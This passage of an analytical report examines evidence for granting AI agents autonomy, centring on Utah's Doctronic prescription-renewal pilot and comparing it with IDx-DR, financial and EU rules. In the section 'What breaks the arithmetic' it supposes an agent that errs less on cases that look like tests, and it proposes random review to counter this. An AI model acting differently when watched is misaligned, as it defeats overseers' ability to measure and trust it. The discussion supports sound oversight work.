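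Counting cases can also understate the cost of fraud. In a second dataset, of European card payments, fraud's share of the total amount approved was about three times its share of the number of payments approved.

### What breaks the arithmetic

A model update can invalidate the evidence, because 3,000 error-free cases from one version don't bound the error rate of the next. Chatrath and colleagues require a new test after any material change to the model, its tools or the kinds of cases it handles. A firm can retest with less work by keeping a set of past cases with known answers and running each new version on them, as long as nobody uses those cases to tune the agent.

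Repeated or similar cases provide less evidence than the same number of distinct cases. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, they succeeded on only 85.8% of groups when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, a stricter version of pass^k. These rates won't carry over to other work because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had gotten wrong.

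The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a single-try accuracy of 97.8%. If its errors were independent, it would have gotten all 16 answers right in about 70% of groups, but it did so in 92.4%. Its errors must therefore cluster on particular questions. This makes the model more consistent but harder to test, because a sample without those questions will make the model look flawless.

For $n$ cases in groups of $m$, with a correlation of $r$ between errors in the same group, the effective number of independent cases is roughly

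$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

If 3,000 error-free renewals consist of 100 groups of 30 similar cases, and the correlation within each group is 0.5, they provide only about as much evidence as 194 independent cases. The upper bound on the error rate is then 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

Errors also correlate across copies of a model. If 100 clinics use the same agent, one unusual drug label could cause the same mistake in all of them on the same day. Different models can also fail on the same question. In one group of four question variants in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three.

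An agent may also behave differently when it suspects a test. If it errs in 0.1% of cases that look like tests and 2% of the rest, more test cases will only make the firm more confident in the wrong figure. Ordinary supervision can also mislead, because, as Taneja and Weber point out, if reviewers reject an agent's bad actions, its record of approved actions partly measures the reviewers. A clinic can reduce both problems by choosing cases for review at random after the agent has committed to its decisions, with no earlier sign of which cases will be chosen. It can hold those decisions until a pharmacist has checked them, so that errors in the sample don't reach patients.

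## How regulators and firms have granted autonomy

In October 2025, Utah became the first US state to approve a plan for an AI system to renew prescriptions without a doctor's sign-off, but a year later a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every renewal. The state has published the contract, early results and its dispute with the medical board, so the pilot shows in unusual detail how a regulator decides whether an agent may act alone.

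### The terms of the Utah pilot

Doctronic, the company behind the system, runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company for a limited time if the agency that enforces those rules agrees. In the signed contract, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreed procedure. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue.

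The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician.
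3. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal. Otherwise it escalates the case.

Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system, and they can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Published accounts disagree about how review declines over time. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) has physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only a 10% sample in the second phase. The contract as signed has different terms:

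| Phase | Patients | Review by licensed physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Utah has since adopted the stricter version of phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an amendment now requires 250 filled prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance. The amendment also removed two drugs, flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and butalbital (for headaches).

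Under the original terms, 250 patients would have been enough to move every drug into phase two, even if only a handful of them took blood thinners. The amendment closes this serious gap, although a group with 250 clean renewals could still have an error rate of 1.2%.

The contract requires Doctronic to report figures including the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it. The contract doesn't set a threshold for any of these figures, so the decision to advance depends on the state's judgment.

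### Results from the first five months

The state released results from the first five months of phase one, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest, which went to a second physician. At least one of the two physicians agreed in 97% of cases. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

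| AI's decision | Physicians' verdict | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the figure but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

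Neither figure measures how many renewals were right. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and had seen a recommendation, so both loyalty and automation bias could have raised agreement. More importantly, they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot didn't ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the physician wouldn't have known either.

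A pharmacy database usually lacks information that a full medical record may contain, such as laboratory results, blood pressure trends and notes from recent visits, according to a policy memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). The office acknowledges that this history is most useful in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. In its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Physician agreement reveals almost no errors caused by missing records, however, because two physicians who both lack the same kidney test can agree and both be wrong.

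The overly cautious escalations are a safer error, and the state said it wasn't rushing to reduce them. Doctronic's co-founder Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would weaken the existing evidence, because the added renewals would be cases the current version declined to approve. If a looser version approved all 87 of the overly cautious escalations in the table and 20 of the 193 appropriate ones, nearly a fifth of the added renewals should have gone to a physician, even though the older version's 91% would still look reassuring.

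About three months after launch, a status note in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. A physician authorized every renewal, so the absence of incidents shows only that the AI was safe with physician oversight. The state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

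### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who get refills without this review can spend years on outdated treatment.

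The state refused the board's call for immediate suspension the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still checking every renewal, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. This was a good response to the call for suspension but a weaker one to the board's wider concern, because the later phases are meant to remove the physician review that the state relied on. The state added that patients would still have to see a physician at regular intervals.

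The policy memo two weeks later gave more weight to several of the clinical concerns. It proposed screening questions about bleeding before each refill of certain blood thinners, with a physician visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. It also proposed a blood test for patients starting refills of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the memo's statement that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

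The memo recommended that Doctronic offer to obtain patients' medical records, offer them a telehealth visit, and record why any decline, but it did not make either the records or the visit mandatory. The office feared that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. That concern about access is reasonable, but the main gap in the evidence remains.

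Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

Independent evaluation came late to Utah's program for AI prescription renewals. In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticized the program for having no plan for such evaluation. The state later began an independent review and added outside validation of the company's data. In October, it announced outside evaluators and several new pilots, as Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

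In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. But in October, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public register, *Authorized AI Pilots*, still listed the pilot in phase one, and the office had not approved any drug group for phase two. The pilot's first term ran until 24 October, and continuing the pilot after that required a new decision. The state deserves credit for not advancing the pilot on a schedule. Because of the delay, the pilot had produced no evidence of how the system performs when nobody checks a renewal first.

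### Pass marks in the newer pilots

Some of Utah's later agreements set the pass marks that Doctronic's lacked. The table shows what each system must achieve before it can move beyond full review in advance, along with its status in October 2026:

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Condition for advancing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions per drug group and state approval | Phase one |
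| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs for stable patients | Over 98% agreement on 250 requests | Not started |
| August AI | Refill drugs from a fixed list | Review of 250 refills and state approval | Not started |
| Nolla Health | Prescribe creams and gels for acne | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stop | Active |
| Expect Fitness | Draft pelvic floor exercise plans | State approval, for the lowest-risk plans only | Not started |

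A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must end the automated process. In a second test, covering Legion's next 1,000 requests, agreement must exceed 99%, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

If only the first physician's verdict counts, Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both Nolla's mark and Legion's. If either physician's approval is enough, its rate rises to 97%, which would pass Nolla's mark but still fail Legion's. Because the definition of agreement can change the outcome, a regulator should set it before any results arrive. Small samples also make a strict mark less strict than it looks. Legion could pass with four disagreements in 250 requests, although its true disagreement rate might be as high as 3.6%.

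Nolla's pilot goes further than the others because its system can issue first-time prescriptions, but an error with an acne cream will usually do less harm than one with a blood thinner. The system assesses photos and structured answers, then chooses from preapproved treatments. The state says two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. This avoids the problem with Doctronic's 97% figure because every case gets a second opinion. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions only one reviewing physician and reports that the first stage is limited to 100 patients.

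The state also requires the newer treatment pilots to return to full physician review after a critical failure or severe adverse event. Because the return is automatic, no one has to argue for withdrawing autonomy while patients are still at risk.

Two other agreements, both master agreements with health systems (Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health), require written approval for each new phase of a pilot. However, a complete request counts as approved if the office doesn't answer within 30 business days, so a pilot could gain autonomy because the office missed a deadline. No pilot had begun under either agreement by October.

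An earlier dental pilot run by Dentacor let a hygienist carry out certain procedures without a dentist's supervision if the hygienist and an AI tool independently reached the same conclusion from an X-ray. If they disagreed, the case went to a dentist. The pilot used agreement to decide whether each case needed a dentist, rather than as a score over many cases.

None of these agreements settles whether federal law allows the systems. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The legal scholar Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal requirements, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

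### Testing against an independent standard

An earlier medical AI system, IDx-DR, did go through FDA review before it worked alone. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA authorized. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and without a specialist having to interpret them, the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

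Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. An outside reading center in Wisconsin determined which of them had retinopathy. Its graders used wider, three-dimensional photographs and a separate scan of the retina, so they had better information than the AI received.

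The trial's preset targets were sensitivity above 85% (the share of diseased patients the system detects) and specificity above 82.5% (the share of healthy patients it clears). IDx-DR achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. About 24% of the patients analyzed had the disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the system would detect about 209 of the 240 with the disease, miss 31, and refer about 71 healthy people unnecessarily.

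These results are much stronger evidence than Doctronic's 97%, though they look worse. The graders had better images that could reveal disease the AI couldn't see, whereas Doctronic's physicians had to rely on what the chatbot collected. Sensitivity also directly measures how well the AI avoids missing disease, the dangerous error, which an overall agreement rate can hide. The trial did involve commercial interests, since Abràmoff founded the company that made IDx-DR, but graders outside the company gave the verdicts.

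Prescription renewals are harder to test this way because no scan shows whether a patient should stay on a drug. The closest equivalent would be the judgment of physicians who have the full medical record.

Autonomous diagnosis has since spread, but mostly to similarly narrow tasks. The FDA cleared two competing retinopathy systems, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In Europe, ChestLink received approval in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal. Most medical AI products still assist a clinician who makes the final decision.

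### What financial supervisors ask of firms

Financial supervisors generally leave the decision about autonomy to the firm and examine it afterwards. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that brokerage firms consider where an agent needs a person in the loop, how to track its actions and how to restrict what it can do. FINRA doesn't specify how accurate an agent must be before a firm removes that person.

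Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, gives more structured guidance in Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Banks and insurers must keep an inventory of their models, including AI, and rate the risk of each. The rating depends partly on a model's complexity and autonomy, and riskier models need more thorough testing and monitoring. In the UK, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied similar principles since 2024 to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The Financial Conduct Authority relies on existing rules, under which it can hold individual senior managers accountable.

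This approach suits a field with thousands of uses, because no single pass mark would make sense for both a trading agent and one that sorts customer emails. Its weakness is that the firm chooses the test, sets the pass mark and benefits from passing. OSFI and the Prudential Regulation Authority both expect people independent of a model's developers to review it, but those reviewers may still work for the same bank, as Doctronic's physicians worked for Doctronic.

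### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Like the logging duties, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act as adopted, and the Commission's proposed delay would cover them too.

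The EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. A lender could therefore let an agent act alone on some loans if its staff could monitor it and intervene. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Data protection law already limits automated lending. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever outcome the score indicates.

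### How much autonomy agents get in practice

Usage data suggest that most agents outside software still have limited freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined tool calls, the actions that agents take through other software, made with its models. Nearly half were for software engineering, and only small shares were for medicine and finance. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are rough because a model inferred them from the content of the requests, and "involved" can mean much less than checking every action.

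The same study shows how people grant autonomy when no regulator sets the steps. New users of Anthropic's coding tool let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. That works for code because a programmer can test it and usually undo it, but a pharmacist has to catch a wrong drug before the patient takes it.

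### Who controls the evidence

The cases differ most in who produces the evidence for autonomy and who decides whether it is good enough:

| Case | Evidence for the next step | Who judges the cases | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Sensitivity and specificity | An outside reading center | The trial protocol, before any results |
| Doctronic | Agreement with physicians | The company's physicians | Nobody, so the state decides case by case |
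| Legion Health | Agreement with physicians | Licensed physicians | The state and the company, by contract |
| A bank under OSFI | Tests that match the model's risk | The bank's independent reviewers | The bank, subject to supervision |
| A user of a coding agent | The user's own experience | The user | The user |

Utah retains control because the company can't advance without the state's written approval. But how well that control works depends on the evidence the state receives, and so far most of it has come from the company.

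The state could improve that evidence during the pilot by having physicians who don't work for Doctronic review a random sample of requests blind, with each patient's full record. The sample would leave out patients whose records nobody can obtain, so the results wouldn't apply to them, and the AI may be most likely to miss something in their cases.
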